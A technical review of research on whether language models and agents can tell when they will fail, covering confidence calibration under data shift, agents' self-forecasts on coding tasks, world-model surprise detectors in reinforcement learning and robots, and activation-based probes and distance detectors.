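Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy school science questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, not as a number it wrote out. On new questions from the same set, accuracy was 92.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.5%. On questions about everyday common sense, accuracy fell to 72.1% and ECE rose to 25.4%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence was about 99.3% on the science questions and 97.5% on the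 common-sense ones. Someone monitoring confidence would then have seen a drop of about 2 points while accuracy fell by 21. On a different set of science questions, accuracy was 92.4% and ECE was 6.7%, so a change of data does not always harm calibration.

Xie and colleagues noticed that ECE is lowest early in fine-tuning and then rises, while accuracy improves only slightly, so their method keeps the model close to its early predictions. This reduced ECE to 1.7% on the original science questions and 12.5% on the common-sense ones. By the same reasoning as before, average confidence now fell by up to 9 points, still less than half the fall in accuracy.

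The models in *CALIBER* do write out their confidence. Finlay and colleagues trained them on maths problems and tested them on trivia, graduate-level science and a set of difficult factual questions. Before calibration training, their 7-billion-parameter model got 76% of the maths problems right but only 5% of the difficult factual questions, and its ECE was 0.208 on maths and 0.720 on the factual questions. In the *CALIBER* method, the model states its confidence twice, before it starts to reason and after it answers. Training rewards the model for matching the first number to the share of its attempts at that question that succeed, and the second to whether this particular answer is right. With this training, ECE was 0.028 on maths and 0.296 on the difficult factual questions. Average confidence was roughly 78% on maths and about 35% on the difficult factual questions. An average of 35%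 is still far too high for a model that gets 5% right, but a drop of more than 40 points would be a useful warning.

Good calibration on familiar questions did not predict good calibration on the difficult factual ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, the 7-billion-parameter model's expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was slightly better on maths, at 0.024, but 0.529 on the difficult factual questions.

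Corrections that engineers apply after training can also fail when the data change. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides a model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose that number using questions with known answers. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested this on four models that answer multiple-choice questions. For a version of Llama-3.1, the expected calibration error was 0.178 without correction. A temperature chosen on similar questions reduced it to 0.022, but one chosen on a general data set raised it to 0.251. The transferred temperature also increased the error for one other model and reduced it for the remaining two.

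Jin and colleagues propose adjusting the model during training instead, so that it spreads its probabilities more widely while still fitting the training data. After the data shifted, this method gave the lowest ECE on three of the four models, including 0.105 on Llama-3.1. But it also lowered accuracy on one of them, Mistral-7B, from 59.8% to 51.6%.

Another approach is to measure how consistently a model answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sampled 100 extra answers to each question and used the share that matched the model's first answer as its confidence. They tested nine models with calibration and test questions from different languages, maths collections or question-answering collections. Agreement had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.074, compared with 0.236 when the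 models wrote out their own confidence. Agreement isn't fitted to the calibration questions, so it doesn't suffer when they differ from the test questions. A version that needs less computation, trained to predict agreement from a single answer, averaged 0.110.

| Test | Source of the confidence | ECE without shift | ECE with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: school science to common sense | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.065 | 0.254 |
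| | Fine-tuning tied to early predictions | 0.017 | 0.125 |
| Finlay and colleagues: maths to three other subjects, 7-billion-parameter model | Before calibration training | 0.208 | 0.276–0.720 |
| | *CALIBER* | 0.028 | 0.082–0.296 |
| Jin and colleagues: general data to multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Zollo and colleagues: one maths collection to another | Predicted agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 |
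| | Agreement across 100 extra answers | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Zollo and colleagues: one question-answering collection to another | Predicted agreement | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| | Agreement across 100 extra answers | 0.144 | 0.141 |

Agreement across repeated runs is hard to use for agents, because repeating a long task 100 times takes a lot of time and compute, and some actions can't be repeated. Zollo and colleagues also point out that a model can be consistently wrong. If a search tool returns stale records from last month, every run may use them and reach the same wrong answer.

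### Agents that predict their own success

For an agent, the useful forecast is whether the whole attempt will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. For each attempt, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the proposed change to the code.

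On average, the reviewers gave the finished patches a 73% chance of success for GPT, 61% for Claude and 77% for Gemini. They could hardly tell good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. Estimates made before any work began had slightly higher AUROCs of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, but 100 tasks are too few to establish a difference.

Claude's average confidence fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% at the second and 17% at the third. This decline didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would have gone off in nearly all of them, and it fell further in the successful runs (46 points) than in the failures (38 points). Over the same period, Claude's estimates moved closer to the true success rate (ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21) but became less useful for identifying failures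 (AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52).

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for bugs before estimating whether a patch would work. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line patch an 85% chance. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after finding that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information. The patch failed. Across all tasks, these instructions reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so the reviewer had become more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further for bad patches, but the difference could be due to chance.

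Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming problems. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing problems they would solve from ones they wouldn't. The researchers then gave ten models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and asked for a new estimate after every call. They told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than completing the task.

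All ten models were overconfident on these tasks too. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 in the other study fell. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and only one asked the working agent itself for estimates, so whether confidence rises or falls may depend more on the set-up than on how the work is going. The Sonnet models gained confidence faster in runs that would succeed than in runs that would fail. Their AUROC therefore rose at first, then fell below its starting value as confidence in the failing runs caught up. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after their first tool call. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

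Direct experience of failure made some models more cautious. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid one dollar for correct code and charged one dollar for incorrect code. They chose problems that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve. After eight contracts, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and began to make a profit, but its AUROC didn't improve, which means it got no better at choosing which contracts to accept.

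### Training an agent to forecast failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested whether training could improve these forecasts. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, in three simulated environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). With every action, it wrote a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the attempt would eventually succeed. Training rewarded this number, rescaled to a probability c, according to a version of the Brier score:

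reward = 1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Every step received the final outcome of its attempt as its label.

This rule rewards an agent for stating its confidence honestly. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when the stated confidence c equals p. An agent with a 30% chance of success can expect a reward of 0.79 if it says 30% and 0.43 if it says 90%.

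In the first experiment, Hathidara trained and tested the agent on recordings of attempts by the untrained model. AUROC, measured over individual steps, rose in all three environments. The table compares it with the AUROC of a baseline that predicts success from the step number and the length of the agent's output, without using the stated confidence.

| Environment | Stated confidence, untrained | Stated confidence, trained | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence after removing what step number and length predict |
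|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In ALFWorld and TextWorld, the simple baseline did better than the trained agent. Failed attempts tend to run longer than successful ones, so counting steps helps predict failure without any knowledge of the task. The last column shows that the trained confidence also contained information beyond the step count. The untrained confidence contained almost none, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53 after the same adjustment. The WebShop results are the least certain because the test data included only about 20 successes.

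The untrained model's next-token probabilities signaled coming failure, although its stated confidence did not. Hathidara measured how widely the model spread these probabilities across tokens. A wide spread predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop.

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own live attempts in ALFWorld, with four versions of the reward. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while its success rate stayed at about 20%. Most of this improvement came from learning how few steps belonged to successful attempts. The share was only about 5%, because failed attempts are longer, but the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. After training, the average was between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated the base rate of about 5% would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054,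 depending on the version. The trained agents' Brier scores covered the same range.

The first three steps provide better evidence of real foresight, because step number barely predicts success there. AUROC over these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent that Hathidara rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

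### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent can forecast its failures well without noticing anything during its work. Suppose it attempts an easy task six times and succeeds five times, then attempts a hard task six times and succeeds once. Its stated confidence is 80% throughout every easy attempt and 20% throughout every hard one. Its calibration is good, and its AUROC over the 12 attempts is 0.83. But its confidence never responds to anything that happens during an attempt, so its AUROC among attempts at the same task is 0.5.

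Stated confidence could show that an agent has noticed a change only if it differs between attempts at the same task. If /workspace becomes read-only during one of six attempts, the agent's confidence would have to fall in that attempt and not in the others. The task's difficulty couldn't explain such a fall, because the task is the same in all six. The attempts also have to be compared at the same step number, because confidence can drift during a run, as Claude's did. Even then, a fall might reflect the agent's own mistake. None of these experiments changed the environment during an attempt, so they test only whether agents can tell that an attempt is going wrong for any reason.

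Hathidara measured the two abilities separately in the live ALFWorld experiment. Over the first three steps, the AUROC for ranking tasks by the agent's average confidence was 0.825 before training and between 0.848 and 0.897 after it. The AUROC for telling successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it. None of the four versions of the reward met the target Hathidara had set in advance for this second measure. The before-and-after comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks with both successes and failures, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

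Training mainly moved the ranking of tasks earlier. AUROC at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Hathidara attributes this to the way the method learns from groups of six attempts at a task. When all six fail, nothing in the group shows what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one, so training lowers the agent's confidence on that task from the first step.

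Some evidence suggests that models can learn from their own work. In *CALIBER*, the 7-billion-parameter model was asked unfamiliar questions, and its confidence from the start of its reasoning to the end rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both shifts are small, and the model was judging a finished answer, not watching for changes in its surroundings.

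In TextWorld, live training seemed to improve the comparison between attempts at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but did not rise over whole attempts. Hathidara does not attribute the early gain to the confidence reward, because a comparison with the format-only agent couldn't isolate the cause. The largest gain also came before the environment had responded to any action, so the agent could only have been judging the task and its own first move.

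## Experiments that compare a learned model's predictions with what happens

Researchers change the environment in experiments on agents with a separate trained predictor, which they don't do in experiments on stated confidence. The agent compares its prediction of the next observation with what it then observes, and researchers call the size of the mismatch prediction error, or surprise.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on 41 changes to games and simulated robots.

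### Surprise in a Dreamer agent

The agents use DreamerV2, which learns a world model from experience and then trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. At each step, the world model has a summary h of past images and actions. From h alone, it predicts a probability distribution p(z|h) over z, a compact numerical code for the next image. When the image x arrives, the model computes a second distribution, p(z|h,x), that takes the image into account. The surprise is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the image shows what the history implied, the distributions are nearly the same and the surprise is small. Training reduces this divergence, so surprise is normally low in a familiar environment.

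To choose an alarm threshold for surprise, a designer needs some idea of how much surprise a change will cause. Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the threshold with a comparison. They run the model twice more with an empty history h₀, once with the image and once without it. The detector stays silent as long as

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has no history. It is the model's distance from its full prediction without the image, minus its distance with the image. If the surprise is 2 and the right side is 40 − 10 = 30, there is no alarm. Suppose that after a change the surprise rises to 25 and the image alone becomes less useful, so the right side falls to 35 − 20 = 15. The detector raises an alarm because 25 is greater than 15. If the model is further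 from its full prediction with the image alone than with no information, the right side is negative. The detector then always raises an alarm, because the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the comparison as a useful approximation rather than a guarantee, and it can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed. It also depends on a well-trained model, because early in training it flags everything as new. The comparison has no threshold, so users can't easily accept more false alarms in return for faster detection.

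### Conspicuous and subtle changes

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in ordinary versions of MiniGrid (small puzzles on a grid), four Atari games and four simulated robots, then tested them in altered versions. In MiniGrid, a door might stop opening or every movement go in the opposite direction. In the Atari games, cars became invisible, enemies disappeared or gravity grew stronger. Changes to the robot simulations included longer limbs, stiffer joints, more friction or noisy images. Every test episode contained a change, so they measured false alarms separately in the unaltered environments.

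The KL comparison had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less in every environment. The table compares some of its results with those of RIQN (recurrent implicit quantile network), an older detector. For the KL method, the AUROC is for the surprise score alone, and the delay is for the full comparison.

| Change | AUROC, KL method | Delay in steps, KL method | AUROC, RIQN | Delay in steps, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
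| Freeway (Atari): cars become invisible | at least 0.99 | at most 0.01 | 0.94 | 2.9 |
| MiniGrid: movements reversed | 0.99 | at most 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.3 |
| Walking robot: large increase in friction | at least 0.99 | 5.9 | 0.72 | 13.6 |
| Seaquest (Atari): gravity grows stronger | 0.95 | 45.8 | 0.39 | 157.3 |
| Boxing (Atari): one arm stops working | 0.71 | 52.6 | 0.51 | 347.5 |
| Pole on a cart: large increase in joint damping | 0.77 | 25.0 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
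| Four-legged robot: small increase in joint damping | 0.51 | 89.8 | 0.43 | 94.3 |
| Four-legged robot: large increase in joint damping | 0.51 | 112.9 | 0.49 | 103.0 |

Detection was almost perfect when cars vanished or controls reversed, because the next image contradicted the prediction. The four-legged robot's stiffer joints went essentially undetected. These agents see only images, and the stiffer legs may have looked much like normal ones. The delays of 90 to 113 steps don't show that the method eventually detected the change. An alarm that went off at random on 1% of steps would take 100 steps on average, so chance alone could explain these delays if the method's false-alarm rate is per step and close to its 1% ceiling.

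*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) introduced RIQN, which predicts a distribution for each feature of the next observation from the features' earlier values. The detector adds up the prediction errors with CUSUM. Its false-alarm rate was 17% to 43% on the Atari games, 52% on MiniGrid and up to 68% on the pole-and-cart task. The high rate on the pole-and-cart task explains why RIQN raised an alarm within two steps when the pole joint was made stiffer. Its score barely distinguished the changed runs from normal ones, and it would probably have raised an alarm within a few steps even without the change.

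RIQN is also a fairly weak baseline. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that RIQN tied with an ensemble of dynamics models on older benchmarks but did significantly worse on newer ones. The KL method's results also depend on the world model. When Zollicoffer and colleagues adapted the method to a transformer world model, the AUROC for detecting frozen cars in Freeway dropped from 0.985 to 0.68.

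The world model's surprise had little effect on how the agent chose its actions. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared surprise with the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the available actions. The two were only weakly related, whether or not the detector had raised an alarm. The policy kept choosing actions with about the same certainty even though the world model contained a signal of the change. A designer has to connect the alarm to the agent's behaviour for the agent to stop or replan.

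### Unfamiliar is not the same as changed

In another MiniGrid test, FakeGoal, the goal square stops working. Zollicoffer and colleagues counted an observation as new only if it involved that square. By this standard, the KL method's accuracy was 0.49 and RIQN's was 0.21.

Many of the KL method's alarms came instead from gaps in the agent's training. During training, the agent had always gone from the left side of the map, through a door, to the goal on the right. It had no reason to look back, so its world model had learned little about how the open door looks from the other side. When the agent later turned around, the detector flagged the view, although the door had not changed. After the researchers trained an agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

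High surprise means that the world model predicted badly, which can happen because the world has changed or because the model never learned that part of it. A robot that only has to stop when its policy becomes unreliable may not need to know which, but an agent that has to revise its world model does. If the goal has stopped working, the agent should discard an assumption, but if it is seeing the back of a door for the first time, it should keep what it knows and add to it.

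More exploration fixes the problem only if designers know which situations the agent needs to see during training. But as a policy improves, it tends to concentrate on the routes that earn the most reward, so the world model gets less experience of everything else. A highly skilled agent's detector may therefore raise alarms as soon as the agent leaves its usual route.

### What else affects prediction error

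Even in familiar surroundings, prediction error depends on more than whether an assumption has been broken. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA2, a model that predicts compact representations of video, on computer-generated clips of a falling ball. Below the ball is either a solid platform or an opening, and the ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping over the opening and falling through the platform are impossible, and the other two outcomes are normal.

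The model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. So the impossible event had the higher error over the opening, but the normal event had the higher error on the platform. Hristov and colleagues then used separate clips to set a single error threshold. With that threshold, the model flagged about 77% of the impossible events, but also about 69% of the possible ones, including every clip in which the ball came to rest normally on the platform.

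Hristov and colleagues also tested three world models that take an agent's actions as input. The models' errors rose when they were given the wrong action for the outcome shown, so they do use the action. But in a simulated pushing task, changing a colour raised the error of one model, DINO-WM, about 16 times as much as reversing the action did, although both edits altered the pixels by similar amounts. An agent that monitors this kind of error could therefore flag a repainted object but miss a reversed motor.

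*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors readily caught corrupted observations and abrupt switches between regimes, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of the agent's actions were hard to detect. A detector's scores can drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so Mittag and colleagues compared each score after a fault with scores from normal runs at the same time step. The difficult faults were still hard to detect with this comparison.

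One of the eight detectors shows how designers can allow for ordinary randomness. Each member of an ensemble of trained predictors samples several possible next states, and the detector uses only the error of the closest sample:

score = min over all samples of ‖observed state − predicted state‖².

If the lander might reasonably drift left or right, some samples should match whichever happens. The score is high only if no sample comes close to the actual outcome. But an ensemble with widely spread predictions can miss a real fault, because one prediction may match the faulty outcome by chance.

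Corrupted sensors are easier to detect than changes in an action's effect because they alter the observation directly. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) found that surprise grows in proportion to the noise added to the observations, and used surprise to decide which sensor inputs the agent should reject. When an action's effect changes, the new state may look ordinary and be wrong only in relation to what the agent did.

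### From detecting a fault to identifying it

Several groups have tested prediction error on physical robots. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) used DreamerV3 to predict the next 16 steps and compared the predictions with what happened. They flew a 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square and hit it with a broomstick. The average prediction error jumped, then returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter regained its balance. The error showed that something unusual had happened but did not identify what it was.

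Averaging the prediction error over all measurements can also hide a fault. In a simulated test, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow joint. The average error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, and the largest mismatch was in the elbow's rotation speed. But the average had reached about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the undamaged arm was picking up a ball. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would have flagged normal work first. Monitoring the elbow's error separately would have worked better and would also have shown which part was faulty.

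*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis et al., 2026) presents a system that monitors a machine using two networks. A world model predicts the machine's next state, and a second network estimates physical properties, such as the strength of each motor, from the last 64 time steps. The system raises an alarm if either the prediction error or the estimate moves too far from its normal range. The researchers trained both networks in simulation, varying motor strength between 50% and 150% of normal.

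In a test on a physical crane, AWARE monitored a machine that people operated by hand, rather than an agent checking itself. Of the 240 runs, 80 were normal, 40 included a collision with the load and 120 had a weakened motor. The main measure was average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across different hit rates. A random signal scored 0.17. With precise motion tracking, AWARE scored 0.93 and the best alternative scored 0.90. With only cameras, which give noisier data, AWARE scored 0.77 and the best alternative scored 0.61.

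Prediction error was better at detecting collisions, while the estimates were better at detecting motors at 50% or 75% strength, which the training had covered. The estimates were also more robust to noise. On camera data, prediction error alone scored 0.46 and the estimates alone scored 0.69. AWARE also used the estimates to identify the weakened motor in 88% of cases from camera data. The estimates settled about 80 time steps (four seconds) after the fault began.

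AWARE calculates prediction error with its world model set to normal motor conditions, even when its other network estimates that a motor has weakened. In one version, letting the world model use the latest estimates reduced average precision from 0.90 to 0.81 for prediction error alone. This matters for any agent that keeps learning, because a model that adjusts to a fault starts to predict the faulty machine correctly, which shrinks the error that would have revealed the fault. The drawback of keeping the reference fixed is that a harmless move to new operating conditions may set off false alarms.

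Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, study faults that alter every command on its way to the motors, for example by rotating each movement. Their method, ACTUS, computes what the world model would have predicted under various such faults and looks for the fault that best explains the observations. The total prediction error is a poor guide to these faults. Suppose a model predicts 100 numbers, each with a normal error of one standard deviation, and a fault shifts one of them by one standard deviation. The sum of squared errors rises on average from 100 to 101, but it normally varies by about 14, so the rise is too small to notice. A detector designed to monitor only the affected number would measure a shift of a full standard deviation. The total can even fall when a fault weakens a motor, because the robot then moves less and smaller movements are easier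 to predict.

In simulation, total prediction error had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60 for the weakest faults, where 0.5 is chance. ACTUS's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.21 higher than the strongest alternative's, except where every method was near perfect. ACTUS then adjusted the agent's commands to compensate for the fault it had estimated. In a pushing task, the success rate was 87.3% without faults, 65.0% with uncorrected faults and 86.2% with ACTUS. These results pooled evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault, which a single robot would take much longer to collect.

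Li and colleagues also ran ACTUS on a physical robot arm with its base joint 10 degrees out of position. The joint's own sensors did not detect the error, but ACTUS estimated it at 10.1 degrees using images from a camera on the wrist. Correcting for it reduced the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the arm's normal variation. ACTUS can make this correction because its designers specified the family of possible faults in advance. The alarm must also be reliable, because unnecessary corrections do harm. When the researchers let ACTUS correct commands before any alarm, the success rate on a simulated cube task without faults fell by 7.5 percentage points.

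### Using the error to start relearning

An agent can also respond to an alarm by retraining. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), a robot starts retraining its world model and policy when the error in its predicted observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It leaves out experience from before the change, which may no longer apply.

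When the researchers moved a driving policy from a simulator to a physical one-tenth-scale car, prediction error surged and retraining began. The driving became stable after about eight minutes. They then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip. The car began to spin out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly changed. Only the error for the car's rotation showed a clear peak. The drop in reward showed that something was wrong, but many deployed agents receive no reward signal.

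Domberg and Schildbach don't report how often the rule starts retraining when nothing has changed. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, they would exceed three standard deviations about once every 370 steps, or about every 18 seconds at the car's 20 steps per second. Retraining also takes time and can fail. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent never settled on a stable new policy.

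An agent whose world model is made of explicit rules can detect a change and identify what changed at the same time. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns rules such as "using the yellow key at this door opens it". If the key stops working, the agent can tell which rule failed, correct it after a single observation, and practise in the updated model before it acts again. The tests used small grid puzzles, where a short list of features describes the whole state.

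### What language-model agents lack

In these studies, experimenters chose the changes, and most took effect suddenly and stayed in place. The 41 changes that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested are not a sample of the faults that agents meet in use, so the share detected does not estimate how often agents would notice faults in practice. The results do show that a prediction can reveal a misfit within a step or two if the change strongly affects something the model predicts.

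Most language-model agents don't make such predictions. Before each command, a designer could have the agent write down the output it expects, or could instead measure afterward how low a probability the language model assigned to the actual output. The second method would probably share a weakness of the video models, because unusual wording could lower that probability as much as a broken assumption.

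Asking a general-purpose model whether the evidence shows a problem doesn't replace a predictor either, at least with smaller models. Beddow and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text, video frames from the crane and a description of the interference to look for. It missed 21 of the 40 collisions.

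## Experiments that read a model's hidden activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its hidden activations. A language-model agent without a separate predictor has no prediction errors for a monitor to track, but everything the agent reads changes its hidden activations.

Researchers have tried two kinds of monitor. A distance detector measures how far the model's activations are from those that familiar inputs produce. A probe learns from labelled examples which activations tend to accompany failure.

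### Distance from familiar activations

Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers, x and y. On familiar inputs, each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in a straight line, but (2, 2) fits the usual pattern and (2, −2) breaks it. The Mahalanobis distance d takes the pattern into account:

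d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here z is the new activation, μ is the mean of the familiar ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. With two numbers, the formula becomes d² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36. The distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2), so a threshold of 4 would flag only (2, −2), which breaks the pattern. The calculation is the same for thousands of numbers, and it needs no examples of failure.

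A text produces one list of activations per token, and earlier detectors averaged these lists before measuring the distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging can hide an anomaly. In its toy example, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0). Its method learns several weighted averages that emphasise different tokens, then adds up the squared distances.

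The test of AP-OOD used a model that summarises BBC news articles. The unfamiliar texts were articles from other publishers, forum posts and chat dialogues. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of familiar texts, the Mahalanobis distance between averages missed 39.7% of the unfamiliar texts, the best earlier method missed 27.8%, and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. The hardest texts to detect were articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which most resemble BBC articles. The Mahalanobis distance missed 92.2% of them, and AP-OOD missed 12.9%.

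AP-OOD did much worse on a model that translates English into French, where its best version missed 70.4% of unfamiliar texts. On one collection of news articles, it missed 94%, barely fewer than the 95% that random alarms would miss.

In summarization, the model's output activations were much better for detecting unfamiliar articles than the probabilities it assigned to its own output. AP-OOD, applied to those activations, had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.64 for the probabilities. In translation the gap was small, 0.77 against 0.72. Hofmann and colleagues explain that an article has many good summaries, so the model spreads its probabilities widely even on familiar articles.

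These were small, specialised models with known training data. A general language model is trained on so much text that it is hard to define what counts as unfamiliar, and its developer may not publish the training data. As with prediction error, an unfamiliar input need not mean that the world model no longer fits reality, and a silent fault can produce inputs that look familiar.

### Probes and their own training data

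*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses probes to look for mistakes in tool calls, the commands with which a language model operates other software. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) records the activations z at the last token of each call and labels the call 0 if it was correct and 1 if it was wrong. It then fits

p = σ(w · z + b),

where p is the estimated probability of an error, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With two activations, the probe amounts to a straight line across a plane, and calls on one side of it are more likely to be wrong. Because a probe learns which differences go with errors, it can ignore an input that is unusual but harmless.

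However, the probe is also a trained model, so it too can stop fitting reality. If the agent's surroundings change, its activations may fall where the probe had no training examples, and the line that separated past successes from failures may not separate new ones. The probe's output doesn't show this, because a linear probe becomes more confident the further an activation lies from the line, even if the activation is very different from its training examples.

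*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes partly separated correct from incorrect answers on their training data, but this separation largely collapsed when they were applied to a different task. New probes trained on the new data still performed well, so the activations still contained information about correctness but represented it differently. The effect was strongest for long answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise found that probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of many turns, and an agent's working record is usually long and spans many turns.

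### Why results on shifted data disagree

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested detectors that use a model's activations to identify hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. A simple linear probe on Llama-2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.80 on their main dataset, RAGTruth, which contains answers that models generated from supplied documents. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.51 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The other detectors they transferred to SQuAD scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

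Part of the high score on RAGTruth came from a shortcut. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of answers that turned structured data into prose, but in only 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flagged every structured-data answer reached an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a leading detector. A probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the activations, presumably because its prompts contained JSON, so a detector could score well on RAGTruth by recognising JSON.

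Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different method in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their tasks, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had established that the model does this systematically, by comparing the price with each bound and then combining the two results. To locate the activations that hold these intermediate results, the researchers copy a small part of the activations from one prompt into another and check whether the answer changes as this procedure predicts.

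Counterfactual simulation, their best method, uses the same operation to judge a new answer. It copies the intermediate result from the new question into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model's answers to those prompts change as they should, the model probably handled the new question in its usual way, and the new answer gets a high score. The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, adding typing errors or rephrasing the question. Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUROC in eight of these ten tests.

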